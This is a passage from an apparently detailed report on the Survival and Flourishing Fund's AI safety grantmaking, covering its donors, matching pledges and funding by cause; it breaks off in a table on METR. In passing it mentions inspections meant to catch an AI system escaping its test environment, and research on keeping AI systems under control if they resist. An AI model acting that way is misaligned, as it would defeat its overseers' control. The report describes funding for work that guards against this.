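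Tallinn came to favor government limits on AI development. As an investor in Anthropic, he had tried to influence the company's governance. He turned down a board seat and argued that it should go to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to represent his concerns, according to Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*. By 2023 he had concluded that the company's new models were too risky despite its good intentions. He told Semafor that the best thing governments could do was to cap the computing power used to train new models.

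Some of his later grants fit this view. In 2024 he supplied $2.7 million of the $4.1 million in SFF's round on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are mechanisms built into AI chips to enforce rules about their use. The Initiative Committee added $900,000 for prototypes. A cap on computing power would be easier to enforce if the chips could show that a developer was complying. The committee's $300,000 for analysis relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for export controls, also concerns government control of chips.

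These grants are a small part of his giving, though, and SFF broadened its rounds rather than narrowing them to match his policy views. For 2026 it created the three themed rounds for work that earlier rounds "may not have historically" supported. Its reasons still often involve AI. For example, it presents human self-enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with AI, and suggests that how humans treat animals now may shape how AI systems treat sentient life later. But the climate and animal rounds are open to projects that have nothing to do with AI.

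Most of Tallinn's money goes to organisations in the United States, which one reader found surprising for a European. Tallinn said there were better options there, and that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew about the subject was in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from some people in Oxford. He found his collaborators among them.

A reader asked Tallinn whether the software projects he funds could be misused. He replied that unexpected side effects could cancel the expected value of nearly all projects aimed at the long-term future, because the intended benefits are often several causal steps away.

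Tallinn introduced Matching Pledges in 2025, calling them an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". He said this before the 2025 round had reported its results, so he already expected more good applications than he was willing or able to fund.

### The inspection prize

Tallinn has also committed at least $5 million that would not appear in SFF's list of grants. SFC is offering a prize of $5–20 million for starting what it calls "Independently Supervised Peer-Assisted" inspections between leading AI companies. Before a model's release, the inspections would look for security risks such as leaks from a laboratory or an AI system escaping its test environment.

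Tallinn guarantees the first $5 million of the prize and will contribute up to $5 million more "at a 1:2 matching rate with other funders". This appears to mean that he gives one dollar for every two from them, because his full contribution would then require $10 million from other funders, bringing the prize to its $20 million maximum, half of it from him.

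## Which other donors have joined, and on what terms?

Five donors besides Tallinn appear in SFF's table. Four of them together gave about $4.4 million between 2020 and 2024, roughly 3% of everything listed before 2026. The fifth, Dustin Moskovitz, gave $29.0 million, all in the 2026 Main Round, where it made up 46% of the total.

### How Funders share a round

Funders in the same round use the same Recommenders, but each Funder decides how far to defer to each Recommender. A second Funder therefore adds its own budget and its own set of curves for the Recommenders. It can presumably also adjust the final amounts, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund allowed Tallinn to do in 2025.

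The budgets still affect each other, because an applicant's next dollar is worth less once someone else has paid for its most useful work. Mowshowitz explains that on Lightcone Commons, the newer platform that uses the same method, funders with overlapping preferences split the cost. Suppose two Funders have $100,000 each, and both rely on a Recommender who would give project X its first $100,000 and then turn to project Y. If the Funders take turns, each pays $50,000 to X and $50,000 to Y. If they gave privately without coordinating, X might get $200,000 and Y nothing.

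A donor's share of a joint grant is weak evidence of what that donor thinks of the recipient, because the share also depends on how much the other Funder was willing to pay.

LessWrong's $430,000 grant in the first half of 2020 is an early example. The table splits it three ways, but SFF's own account held Tallinn's money, so Tallinn paid 93% in total and Jed McCaleb paid 7%.

### The donors before 2026

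McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency ventures Ripple and Stellar, gave about $250,000 in each of the four rounds of 2020 and 2021, which suggests a fixed budget per round. In the last of these rounds, all of his money went to a collaboration between BERI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. Tallinn gave the same project $248,000, so they split the cost almost equally.

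The Casey and Family Foundation appears only once in SFF's table, for a $500,000 grant to Lightcone Infrastructure in the second half of 2021, more than the $380,000 Tallinn gave Lightcone in the same round. The table identifies the foundation only by name.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Tallinn co-founded to reduce risks from powerful technologies, was a Funder in at least three rounds. Its share of the funding in the first-half 2023 round is unknown. In the second-half round, FLI gave $1.55 million to four of the 47 recipients. About 90% of this went to three policy groups: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, The Future Society and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Tallinn gave those three groups $72,000 in total, including $1,000 to the Oxford group.

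FLI also joined the 2024 round on AI chip hardware, giving $1,000,000. Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the drug-discovery company Recursion, gave $400,000. Of the nine grants the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists for that round, Tallinn funded the four to companies and FLI funded the five to universities and non-profits. Borgeson contributed to all nine.

Curves for Recommenders would be unlikely to produce such a clean division on their own. Either FLI had limited its money to non-profits beforehand, or the Funders agreed on who would pay whom after the software had set the amounts. Either way, the name in the source column partly reflects administrative convenience, which is another reason not to read it as a donor's personal choice.

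### Dustin Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz's $29 million contribution to SFF is a small part of his philanthropy. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded the foundation Good Ventures and are the main funders of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Open Philanthropy's short biography *Dustin Moskovitz*. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the couple's donations at more than $4 billion so far, including over $600 million in fiscal 2025. The largest share has gone to global health. His SFF contribution equals less than 5% of the couple's giving in fiscal 2025.

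The sum is small even compared with Coefficient's individual grants for AI safety. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the non-profit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

How and why Moskovitz joined SFF's round is not publicly documented. SFF named Tallinn as the Funder in its call for applications, which were due on 22 April 2026. Mowshowitz, a Recommender that year, wrote before the results that the round had more money than earlier ones. He may have been referring to a second donor or to a larger budget from Tallinn.

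SFF has listed foundations as donors in other rounds, but it lists this money under Moskovitz's own name. This suggests that he gave personally rather than through Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but the table doesn't confirm it.

In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a Recommender from that year's round, whom commenters call Zach, complained that SFF's evaluators pay too little attention to whether their grants replace money that Good Ventures would have given. If Good Ventures already intends to cover an organisation's whole budget, a grant from Tallinn may only save Good Ventures the same amount. Zach wrote that Good Ventures is often happy for other AI safety donors to skip the groups it funds fully and support good projects that it doesn't fund.

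Moskovitz's participation complicates this advice. When he gives through SFF to a group that Good Ventures also supports, much of the money comes from the same fortune. Any advantage of also giving through SFF would have to come from the different evaluators, since Coefficient's staff choose its grants and SFF relies on a changing group of outsiders.

### The two donors' grants in 2026

Moskovitz contributed to 70 of the 115 grants in the Main Round, always together with Tallinn. Tallinn paid for the other 45 alone. These are the twelve largest, in millions of dollars:

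| Recipient | Moskovitz | Tallinn, direct | Tallinn, marked ‡ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 3.01 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Oath Technologies | 0.24 | 2.73 | – |
| Atlas Computing | 0.73 | 2.05 | – |
| METR | – | 0.78 | 1.43 |
| Effective Institutions Project | 1.72 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| AI Alignment Foundation | 1.54 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Palisade Research | 1.36 | 0.48 | – |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
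| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| PauseAI Global | 0.48 | 1.02 | – |
| Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation | 1.17 | <0.01 | 0.19 |
| AI Futures Project | – | 1.31 | – |

Tallinn and Moskovitz are each the larger donor to six of the twelve recipients. Tallinn's two largest direct grants went to Oath Technologies and Atlas Computing, which both receive their money through Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up new research organisations. Moskovitz gave nothing to METR, which measures the capabilities of AI models, or to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He also gave nothing to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which received $826,000 from Tallinn.

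These gaps may not mean much, since the Recommenders Moskovitz relied on may have preferred other applicants, or Tallinn's money may already have met the need. Moskovitz supported several policy research groups other than GovAI, so a general dislike of such work can't explain that gap.

His share was highest in areas outside AI. He supplied 96% of the $1.62 million for two biosecurity projects, SecureBio and SecureDNA, and 90% of the $2.11 million for two longevity groups, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death.

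Tallinn is a source for every grant in the round, even where his part is tiny. His Speculation Grants probably explain some of this, but they may not explain all of it, because in six joint rows his whole contribution is under $10,000, less than the smallest Speculation Grant in the 2025 announcement.

Moskovitz's money may have replaced some of Tallinn's in 2026, since Tallinn gave almost the same total as in 2025 but much less to organisations that both men funded. Eleven organisations got at least $500,000 from Tallinn in 2025 and money from both men in 2026. Tallinn's contributions to these eleven fell from $9.5 million to $4.0 million, while Moskovitz gave them $10.3 million. Another six organisations that got at least $500,000 from Tallinn in 2025 relied on him alone in 2026, and his contributions to them rose slightly, from $5.7 million to $6.0 million.

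This is what one would expect if Moskovitz took over part of the cost of some grants, freeing Tallinn's money for others. But the comparison depends heavily on METR, whose funding from Tallinn rose from $0.5 million to $2.2 million. Without that increase, Tallinn's giving to the second group would have fallen by 28%. That is still only half the fall in the first group, but opinions and budgets also change from year to year. SecureDNA, for instance, lost almost all of its $1.5 million from Tallinn and received only $662,000 from Moskovitz.

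The 46% figure also understates Moskovitz's importance to recipients that need guaranteed funding. The pledges all appear to be Tallinn's, so Moskovitz supplied about 54% of the unconditional money.

### Matching Pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants who want a Matching Pledge propose how much outside money to raise, a matching rate and a deadline. For every dollar the recipient raises, the Funder adds one dollar at a rate of 1x, 25 cents at 0.25x and four dollars at 4x.

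Applicants also choose how much they would like as an ordinary grant before any of the money becomes conditional. In SFF's example, a fictional institute asks for a baseline of $35,000 and hopes to raise $50,000 from outside donors at a 2x match, so the pledge can't exceed $100,000. What it gets depends on the total that the S-Process recommends:

| Total recommendation | Ordinary grant | Matching Pledge |
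|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | – |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

In return for the risk, the applicant gets a boost in the S-Process. The software first calculates what every applicant would receive without matching and how valuable that money would be according to the Recommenders' curves. It then calculates the expected value with the outside donations included. The second value divided by the first is the applicant's "leverage multiplier". The software multiplies every Recommender's curve for that applicant by this number and runs the allocation again.

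For example, suppose an applicant would receive $100,000, all as a 1x matching pledge, and the Recommenders think a second $100,000 would do 60% as much good as the first. If the applicant is certain to raise the outside money, the multiplier is 1.6. A lower matching rate increases the multiplier because each of the Funder's dollars brings in more outside money, but it also makes the pledge harder to claim. At 0.25x, the same $100,000 requires $400,000 in donations. The software also accounts for how much of the pledge the recipient is expected to claim.

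This calculation can overstate the pledge's effect because it counts donations that might have arrived anyway. Under SFF's rules, recipients can count gifts that donors promised before the pledge, as long as the money arrives after it. Donors don't need to know that the pledge exists. An organisation can therefore receive matching money for gifts from its existing supporters, although applicants may exclude a regular donor from the match.

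Donations that come directly or indirectly from SFF or the round's Funders don't count. In SFF's example, gifts from Tallinn or any entity he funds are ineligible. Moskovitz is also a Funder in 2026, so the rule, read literally, would stop grants from Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving from counting toward that round's 39 pledges. SFF wrote the example for a round with a single Funder and may not intend this result. If it does, recipients have to find money beyond one of the largest sources of AI safety funding, which would be difficult but would fit the programme's aim of diversifying their support.

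Recipients can claim part of a pledge. After each quarter, they send SFF proof of the donations. Once SFF has checked them, the Funder pays if the matching money for that quarter is at least $10,000. The pledges aren't legally binding.

In 2025, SFF recommended $9.7 million in conditional money to 29 of the 88 recipients. Three of them account for about 40% of it:

- MIRI's entire $1,607,000 was conditional. It had a 1:1 match and a deadline of 31 December.
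- Palisade Research could count on only $10,000 of its $1,133,000.
- PIBBSS, a research programme now called Principles of Intelligence, could count on $20,000 of its $1,014,000.

These organisations apparently chose low baselines or none, which would have increased their boost but left them with little if their fundraising failed. SFF doesn't seem to have published how much recipients eventually claimed. The last available deadline for the 2025 pledges was 30 September 2026, so any part that recipients hadn't matched by then has lapsed.

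Zach called matching "a fine idea" but its implementation "a mess". He guessed that most Recommenders didn't understand how it worked, partly because SFC explained the details only at the very end of the process. He expected several of them to leave the matching settings at their defaults, which he thought might be systematically wrong. The software would then apply a boost that those Recommenders had never really endorsed. He added that applicants can't predict how opting in will affect their chances.

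His post gives no examples of recommendations that went wrong because of this, and he wrote it before the round's results. But another Recommender from the same round endorsed the post in a comment, and Mowshowitz considered its specific criticisms valid, though he still viewed SFF positively. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, replied at length, correcting claims about the workload and the software. He did not address the criticism of matching, but said SFC would collect feedback and interview Recommenders as the round ended.

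### Lists for other donors

Donors can also use SFF's evaluations without becoming Funders, through its lists of further funding opportunities, which show where additional money would have gone.

For the 2025 list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran the allocation under two scenarios, one with an extra $5 million and one with an extra $15 million. Tallinn's curves for the Recommenders covered only the first $5 million, so SFF divided the remaining $10 million among the Recommenders in proportion to his existing curves. The $15 million scenario is therefore partly an extrapolation of his preferences. SFF left out amounts that were both under $100,000 and under 10% of what the organisation had requested.

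The list has 55 entries, most of them for organisations the round had already funded. With an extra $5 million, the largest amounts would have gone to SecureBio ($780,000) and Manifold for Charity ($580,000), a charity connected with the prediction market Manifold. METR would have received $220,000 from the first $5 million but $1.21 million from the full $15 million, more than anyone else on the list. METR could evidently still use much more funding, and a year later Tallinn's grant and pledge to it came to $2.2 million.

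There is no public evidence that the lists have led to any donations. SFF asks donors to email if they make a significant contribution after reading one, but it hasn't reported any replies. A donation to a listed organisation would be weak evidence that the list prompted it, because many of these organisations were raising money from the same donors in other ways.

Lightcone Commons offers donors more control. Its website says that funders can join or leave at any time without committing money in advance, and can split costs with others. According to Mowshowitz, anyone giving away at least $100,000 in 2026 could take part, and 2% of the money would go to the evaluators who directed it and 3% to the platform. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round and has now decided those grants.

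Zach hoped that SFF's Funders would move to Lightcone Commons if it turned out to be better. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, would then run the process for the donors who made it the largest recipient of SFF's 2026 round.

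## How is the money divided among causes, and how has the division changed?

About 40% of the $214 million in SFF's table went to technical AI safety research and 30% to policy and advocacy. Causes other than AI received about 13%, as did the infrastructure of the rationalist and effective-altruist communities, two overlapping movements from which many people in AI safety come. General existential-risk institutes received 3%. Technical research and policy together received about a third of the money in 2019 and 2020, and they have received at least three quarters every year since 2024.

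### Five classes

SFF doesn't sort its grants by cause. The figures in this section come from putting each grant, whole, into the class that best fits what the recipient mainly did at the time:

- **Technical AI safety research** includes training programmes for researchers, evaluations of AI models and hardware security.
- **Policy and advocacy** includes AI strategy and forecasting, journalism, public education about AI, and policy work on catastrophic risks in general.
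- **Rationalist and effective-altruist infrastructure** covers forums, workshops, events, career advice, forecasting platforms and funds that pass money on across several causes.
- **General existential-risk institutes** study or support work on many such risks without specialising in one.
- **Non-AI causes** are everything else, such as biosecurity, longevity, voting reform and scientific publishing.

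Some boundaries are arbitrary. LessWrong counts as infrastructure, although much of its discussion is about AI. A Berkeley project called HealthcareAI uses AI but counts as a non-AI cause because its aim appears to be better health care. A few recipients are obscure, such as Medronho, which received $564,000 in 2025. It counts as technical only because its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, mostly hosts AI safety projects in SFF's table. For 2026, fourteen grants totalling $2.5 million were too unclear to classify.

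The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, with each class's share of the year's listed money in brackets. Matching Pledges count in full.

| Year | Technical | Policy | Infrastructure | General institutes | Non-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 2.1 (28%) | 0.5 (7%) | 2.1 (29%) | 2.0 (27%) | 0.6 (8%) |
| 2021 | 5.4 (28%) | 3.7 (19%) | 6.3 (33%) | 1.1 (6%) | 2.8 (15%) |
| 2022 | 6.8 (37%) | 2.4 (13%) | 3.7 (20%) | 0.7 (4%) | 4.6 (25%) |
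| 2023 | 15.4 (49%) | 4.9 (16%) | 4.9 (16%) | 0.5 (2%) | 5.6 (18%) |
| 2024 | 17.6 (43%) | 15.1 (37%) | 4.5 (11%) | 0.3 (1%) | 3.0 (7%) |
| 2025 | 10.0 (29%) | 18.0 (52%) | 2.4 (7%) | 0.2 (1%) | 3.7 (11%) |
| 2026 Main Round | 29.2 (46%) | 18.6 (29%) | 4.9 (8%) | 0.9 (1%) | 7.0 (11%) |

A cause's share of the money and the amount it receives often change in different ways. Policy's share fell from 52% to 29% between 2025 and 2026, but policy groups received slightly more money because the round was much larger. The amount given to non-AI causes grew by half between 2022 and 2026, although their share fell from a quarter to a ninth.

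Infrastructure's funding fell by about a fifth, from $6.3 million in 2021 to $4.9 million in 2026, while its share of the money fell by three quarters. The general institutes are the only class that never regained its early level of funding. They received about $2 million over 2019 and 2020, when SFF was tiny, and have not received that much in any two years since 2022.

Funding for technical research reversed most sharply. It fell by 43% in 2025, compared with 15% for total funding, and then it almost tripled.

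### Which trends survive a different classification?

Four recipients are especially hard to place. MIRI began as a technical research institute but turned to policy and public communication in 2024, so the table counts its $1.6 million from 2025 as policy and its earlier grants as technical. The table counts Palisade Research as technical because it demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, though it does so largely to inform policymakers and the public. AI Impacts and Epoch AI study how AI is developing. The table counts them as policy, under strategy and forecasting, but someone else could reasonably call their work technical.

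Moving all four in one direction and then in the other gives these ranges:

| Year | Technical | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48–50% | 15–17% |
| 2024 | 42–45% | 36–39% |
| 2025 | 26–34% | 48–56% |
| 2026 Main Round | 43–48% | 28–32% |

So the rise of policy in 2024 and its lead in 2025 don't depend on these four. The order of the two classes in 2024 is less certain, because the Center for AI Safety is also a borderline case. It does research, but it also organised the 2023 public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Counting its $2.1 million in general grants in 2024 as policy would put policy ahead, 43% to 38%.

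Technical work's lead over policy in 2026 also depends on how two grants are classified. The grants to Oath Technologies and Atlas Computing, two of the round's three largest, total $5.8 million and are counted here as technical. Leaving them unclassified would reduce the technical share to 37%, still ahead of policy at 29%, but counting both as policy would put policy slightly ahead. That classification seems hard to justify, because the money for both projects goes through an organisation that sets up research groups.

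In the early years, the shares depend most on how the Center on Long-Term Risk is classified. It studies how advanced AI could lead to large-scale conflict and suffering, and is counted here as technical research. Classifying it as a general institute would lower the technical share in 2021 from 28% to 22% and make the growth of technical research up to 2023 look steeper.

#### Without the Initiative Committee

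Without the Initiative Committee's grants, which bypassed the S-Process, the 2024 shares are 47% technical, 39% policy, 5% infrastructure, 1% general institutes and 7% non-AI. Policy's share still grows when these grants are excluded, but infrastructure's share no longer declines after 2024. It had already fallen to 5% within the S-Process that year and has since risen to 8%.

The 2024 round on AI chip hardware was also unusual, since it accepted only technical proposals on one subject. If that round is left out as well, policy led technical research by 47% to 36% in the main round of 2024. Policy was therefore ahead in the general-purpose rounds of both 2024 and 2025, but its 2024 lead is not visible when the committee and the hardware round are included.

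SFF's 2023 rows are missing $7.6 million in Lightspeed Grants. Even if all of that money had gone to policy, policy's share that year would have been 32%, below the 37% of 2024.

#### AI against everything else

A cruder split, between recipients that work on AI and those that don't, avoids most of these problems. Technical AI research and AI policy together received 35% of the money in 2019–20, 47% in 2021, 51% in 2022, 65% in 2023, 81% in 2024, 82% in 2025 and 76% in 2026. Including policy groups that also cover other catastrophic risks makes these figures a little too high, but they also leave out infrastructure that serves AI safety. Counting Lightcone Infrastructure as AI work would raise the share to 85% for 2025 and 82% for 2026. Biosecurity, the largest non-AI cause in 2025, received about 7% that year and under 3% in 2026.

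The share of money going to AI rose gradually between 2020 and 2024 and then stopped rising. Since then, the large shifts have been between two kinds of AI work.

### Money by track

SFF named the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track after values it considers crucial in the era of AI. According to SFF's *S-Process Tracks*, a society is fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances, and free when people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from those in power. SFF says it uses separate panels because the political left or right tends to adopt such values as its own, and a process that looks for consensus might then neglect them, even if everyone would benefit. It says neither panel is meant to support left-leaning or right-leaning politics in general.

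Applicants can flag an application for either panel or both, but any Recommender can evaluate any eligible application. In 2025, applications that targeted neither value received $18.9 million, more than half of the recommended money, and those that targeted both received $10.7 million. Applications aimed only at fairness received $3.6 million, twice what the three Fairness Recommenders recommended across all applications.

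The next table uses the track totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements for 2024 and 2025. The shares come from sorting each track's recommendations into the five classes.

| Track | 2024 ($ million) | Technical | Policy | 2025 ($ million) | Technical | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 11.78 | 38% | 48% | 14.97 | 19% | 47% |
| Freedom | 3.29 | 22% | 52% | 13.99 | 37% | 55% |
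| Fairness | 2.26 | 42% | 42% | 1.80 | 20% | 80% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | 1.69 | 34% | 53% | 3.58 | 46% | 50% |

The public table doesn't divide the 2026 round by track, so it can't show whether the Freedom Track overshot its estimate again.

The specialised tracks seem to explain little of the rise of policy, even though concentrated power and unequal access to AI are political problems. Without the Freedom and Fairness Recommenders' money, policy's share of the 2025 round would have been 48% instead of 52%. In 2024 the Main Track gave policy nearly the same share as the Freedom Track did. In 2025 the Freedom Track's share was about seven points higher, mostly because of its $1.56 million for MIRI.

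Technical funding fell in 2025 because its share of the Main Track halved. Policy stayed level, while the Main Track's share for non-AI causes rose from 2% to 19%, mostly because of biosecurity and the fertility company Ovelle Bio. Infrastructure also gained a little. The Freedom Track recommended $5.1 million for technical research, compared with the Main Track's $2.9 million.

The tracks affect each other's amounts, however, just as joint Funders do. In 2025 the Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000 for the research programme PIBBSS, and the Main Track recommended only $12,000. The Main Track's Recommenders may have thought well of PIBBSS but seen that it no longer needed their support. The 19% they recommended for technical research may therefore understate how much they valued such research.

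### Why policy grew

Policy's share began to rise before the specialised tracks existed. It was 9% in the first half of 2023, 28% in the second half and 47% in the main round of 2024. Half of the policy money in the second half of 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, whose four grants that round all count as policy. Without those grants, policy's share would have been 16%. Most of the shift in Tallinn's own giving towards policy therefore came between late 2023 and 2024, when SFF also doubled the number of Recommenders.

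One likely reason is that there were more policy groups to fund. The number of policy recipients rose from 15 in both rounds of 2023 to 34 in the main round of 2024, although the total number of grants hardly changed. In 2025, 59% of the policy money went to recipients that don't appear in SFF's table before 2024, compared with 42% of the money for technical research.

Some organisations new to SFF are long established. RAND, the American research organisation, received its first listed grant in 2025, for its technology and security centre. But the AI Policy Institute and the AI Futures Project, which together received a fifth of that year's policy money, were both founded in 2023 or later.

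These figures cover only grant recipients, so the table would look the same if many policy groups had applied before 2024 and Recommenders had turned them down. The supply explanation fits the timing, but the data can't confirm it.

#### The choice of Recommenders

Recommenders have little time, so they rely heavily on what they already know. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 Recommenders faced over 200 applications, even after a first filter, and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the whole process, or about nine minutes per application if they did nothing else. He usually spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time. A Recommender who knows the policy world will therefore probably find good policy grants more easily than good technical ones.

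The evidence for this idea is mixed. SFF named three of the six Main Track Recommenders for 2024: the blogger Scott Alexander, 80,000 Hours founder Benjamin Todd, and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. In 2025 it named four others, including Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI. None of the named Recommenders served on the Main Track in both years, yet policy's share of the track's money changed by only one percentage point. The preference for policy therefore probably reflects more than the tastes of a few people.

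The share of Main Track money going to technical research halved in the year that two of MIRI's leaders joined the panel. MIRI had moved away from such research partly because its leaders doubted it would succeed in time. The two may have contributed to the drop, but the panel had six members, and SFF publishes totals by track, not by person. Since one enthusiastic Recommender can be enough for a large grant, even a small change in the panel could shift several million dollars.

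Tallinn's curves for the Recommenders also influence the division, even when he expresses no view on individual grants. In 2025 the three Freedom Recommenders directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for the Main Track's six. In 2024 they had directed less per person than the Main Track's Recommenders. Either Tallinn had come to value the Freedom Recommenders' judgment more, or they had raised their own estimates of how much good further money would do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement doesn't include the curves that would show which.

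#### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn's priorities, which guide the Recommenders without binding them, don't clearly favour either class. Liron Shapira, a Main Track Recommender in 2026, summarises them for applicants in a post on his newsletter, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). According to the post, Tallinn puts the risk of extinction from AI first and divides the work on it into "restrictive" and "constructive" efforts.

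The restrictive efforts include liability laws, certification of large data centres, speed limits on training runs and a global off switch. Most of these would count as policy, although an off switch would also need engineering. The constructive efforts are meant to make advanced AI go better, given that it may be coming anyway. They include safety guarantees that humans can read and check, automatic shutdown conditions built into hardware, and tools that help groups of people think together, much of which is technical work.

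A Funder with both lists could be satisfied with 52% going to policy in 2025 and with 46% going to technical research in 2026. His priorities help to explain why AI work came to dominate and why SFF held a separate round on chip hardware, but not why money moved from one kind of AI work to the other and back within two years.

### Why technical research recovered in 2026

Dustin Moskovitz's arrival is the obvious candidate. His money did favour technical research, with $12.5 million for it and $7.7 million for policy. But Tallinn's favoured it even more:

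| | Technical | Policy | Infrastructure | General institutes | Non-AI | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, 2025 | 29% | 52% | 7% | 1% | 11% | – |
| Tallinn, 2026 | 49% | 32% | 5% | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| Moskovitz, 2026 | 43% | 26% | 11% | 2% | 16% | 2% |

Tallinn's technical funding rose from $10.0 million to $16.7 million and his policy funding fell from $18.0 million to $11.0 million, while his total hardly changed. Moskovitz's technical grants therefore explain only part of the overall shift toward technical work.

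Moskovitz could still have caused part of the change indirectly, by freeing Tallinn's money for other grants. He paid for most of the large policy grants to the Effective Institutions Project, the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Foundation for American Innovation, which Tallinn had funded alone in 2025. The two donors' combined figures are therefore a more reliable measure of the change than either man's share. In those figures, policy funding stayed about the same in dollars, and nearly all of the growth went to other classes.

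Newcomers account for most of the growth in technical funding. Half of the technical money in 2026, $14.6 million, went to recipients whose names hadn't appeared in SFF's table before, compared with 12% of the policy money. Some of them may be older projects under new names. Without these newcomers, technical funding would have grown by about half instead of almost tripling.

Roughly the same thing happened to policy two years earlier, when a group of new recipients arrived and its share jumped. The change also fits with Mowshowitz's remark that the 2026 round had "much better funding opportunities" than earlier ones, though he was not comparing technical work with policy. Part of the newcomers' money went to hardware security, a field that SFF had encouraged with its 2024 round. TamperSec, a hardware security recipient from that round, also received a further grant.

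The panel's makeup may again have been one factor in the division. At least two of the 2026 Recommenders, Shapira and Alexander, were not named as Recommenders in 2025. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 428* on his blog that he expected the Main Track to keep its recent focus on making AI go well. He mentioned technical safety and policy together and did not suggest that the balance between them would change.

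The three themed rounds on animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement could still raise the non-AI share for 2026, which is now 11%. SFF expected these rounds to distribute $6–12 million. If all of that counts as non-AI, the share will rise to between 19% and 25%, and 25% would equal the previous peak, in 2022. Some of the money may go to projects that combine these subjects with AI, which would make the rise smaller.

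## Which technical AI safety research has been funded?

SFF's early grants for technical AI safety research went mostly to university groups and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Since 2022, most of its funding for this research has gone to independent organisations that study how to make AI systems safe or test what those systems can do. SFF has also paid for security features in AI chips since 2024, and it makes small grants to individual theorists and training programmes.

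### University groups and MIRI

MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley received about four fifths of the technical research funding listed for 2019 and 2020. CHAI, which studies how AI systems could learn what people want instead of pursuing a fixed goal, received $779,000 in the second half of 2020. MIRI received $883,000 over that year's two rounds, when it still mainly did mathematical research on how to control very capable AI systems.

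In the first half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $1,000,000 for machine learning researcher David Krueger's group at Cambridge and $898,000 for Critch's research at CHAI. Critch's interests include open-source game theory, the study of how programs might cooperate or compete when they can read each other's code. Those two grants and $498,000 for CHAI through BERI later in the year made up 44% of the fund's money for technical AI safety research in 2021.

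Krueger's group doesn't appear in the table again. CHAI's last listed grant, in the first half of 2023, brought its total to $2.1 million, or $3.0 million including Critch's grant. MIRI has no listed grants from 2021 to 2023, and its large 2025 pledge came after it had turned to policy.

Universities still receive some technical grants, usually smaller ones. The exception is the Initiative Committee's $4 million for Mila in 2024, the largest grant in SFF's table.

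### Independent laboratories and evaluators

The change began in 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research and FAR AI together received $4.0 million, well over half of that year's funding for technical research. The next table lists the nine independent organisations with the largest totals, excluding Atlas Computing and Oath Technologies, which appear only in 2026. Amounts are in millions of dollars and include Matching Pledges.

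| Recipient | Main work | Largest year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | How AI systems fail, including under deliberate attack | 3.56 (2023) | 6.3 |
| METR | Measuring what AI models can do | 3.25 (2023) | 6.2 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrating dangerous behaviour in AI systems | 1.84 (2026) | 3.9 |
| Center for AI Safety | Safety research and public statements | 2.17 (2024) | 3.9 |
| Topos Institute | Mathematics and software for modelling complex systems | 1.05 (2022) | 3.3 |
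| Center on Long-Term Risk | Conflict and suffering that AI could cause | 1.33 (2023) | 3.1 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | How AI systems and people affect each other in large groups | 1.58 (2026) | 2.8 |
| Alignment Research Center | Theory of how to align advanced AI | 2.18 (2022) | 2.4 |
| Redwood Research | Keeping AI systems under control even if they resist | 1.27 (2022) | 2.4 |

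The total for the Center for AI Safety leaves out its Action Fund and the $300,000 for export-control analysis. METR's total includes the $3.2 million it received while it was still ARC's evaluations team. ARC's $2.2 million from 2022 was for general support, so some of it may also have paid for evaluations.

Six of the nine received their largest annual totals in 2022 or 2023, although SFF's technical funding in 2026 was almost twice that of 2023. Since 2023, ARC has had one grant, $197,000 in 2024, and Redwood has had none. Evaluators may still have been interested in Redwood's work, but Redwood now has its large grant from Coefficient Giving, so another million from SFF would have made much less difference than it did in 2022.

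An organisation can receive a large grant without a strong supporter among the Recommenders, as FAR AI did in 2025. Of the $919,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for it, $676,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that averages the Recommenders' curves, and only $63,000 came from the Main Track. Apparently many Recommenders saw moderate value in giving FAR AI more money, but few ranked it above their own favourites. Palisade's $1,133,000 came more evenly from the Main Track ($477,000), the Freedom Track ($441,000) and the simulated evaluator ($216,000).

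#### METR's uneven funding

METR shows how much one recipient's grants can vary:

| Round | Listed amount | Not conditional on matching |
|---|---|---|
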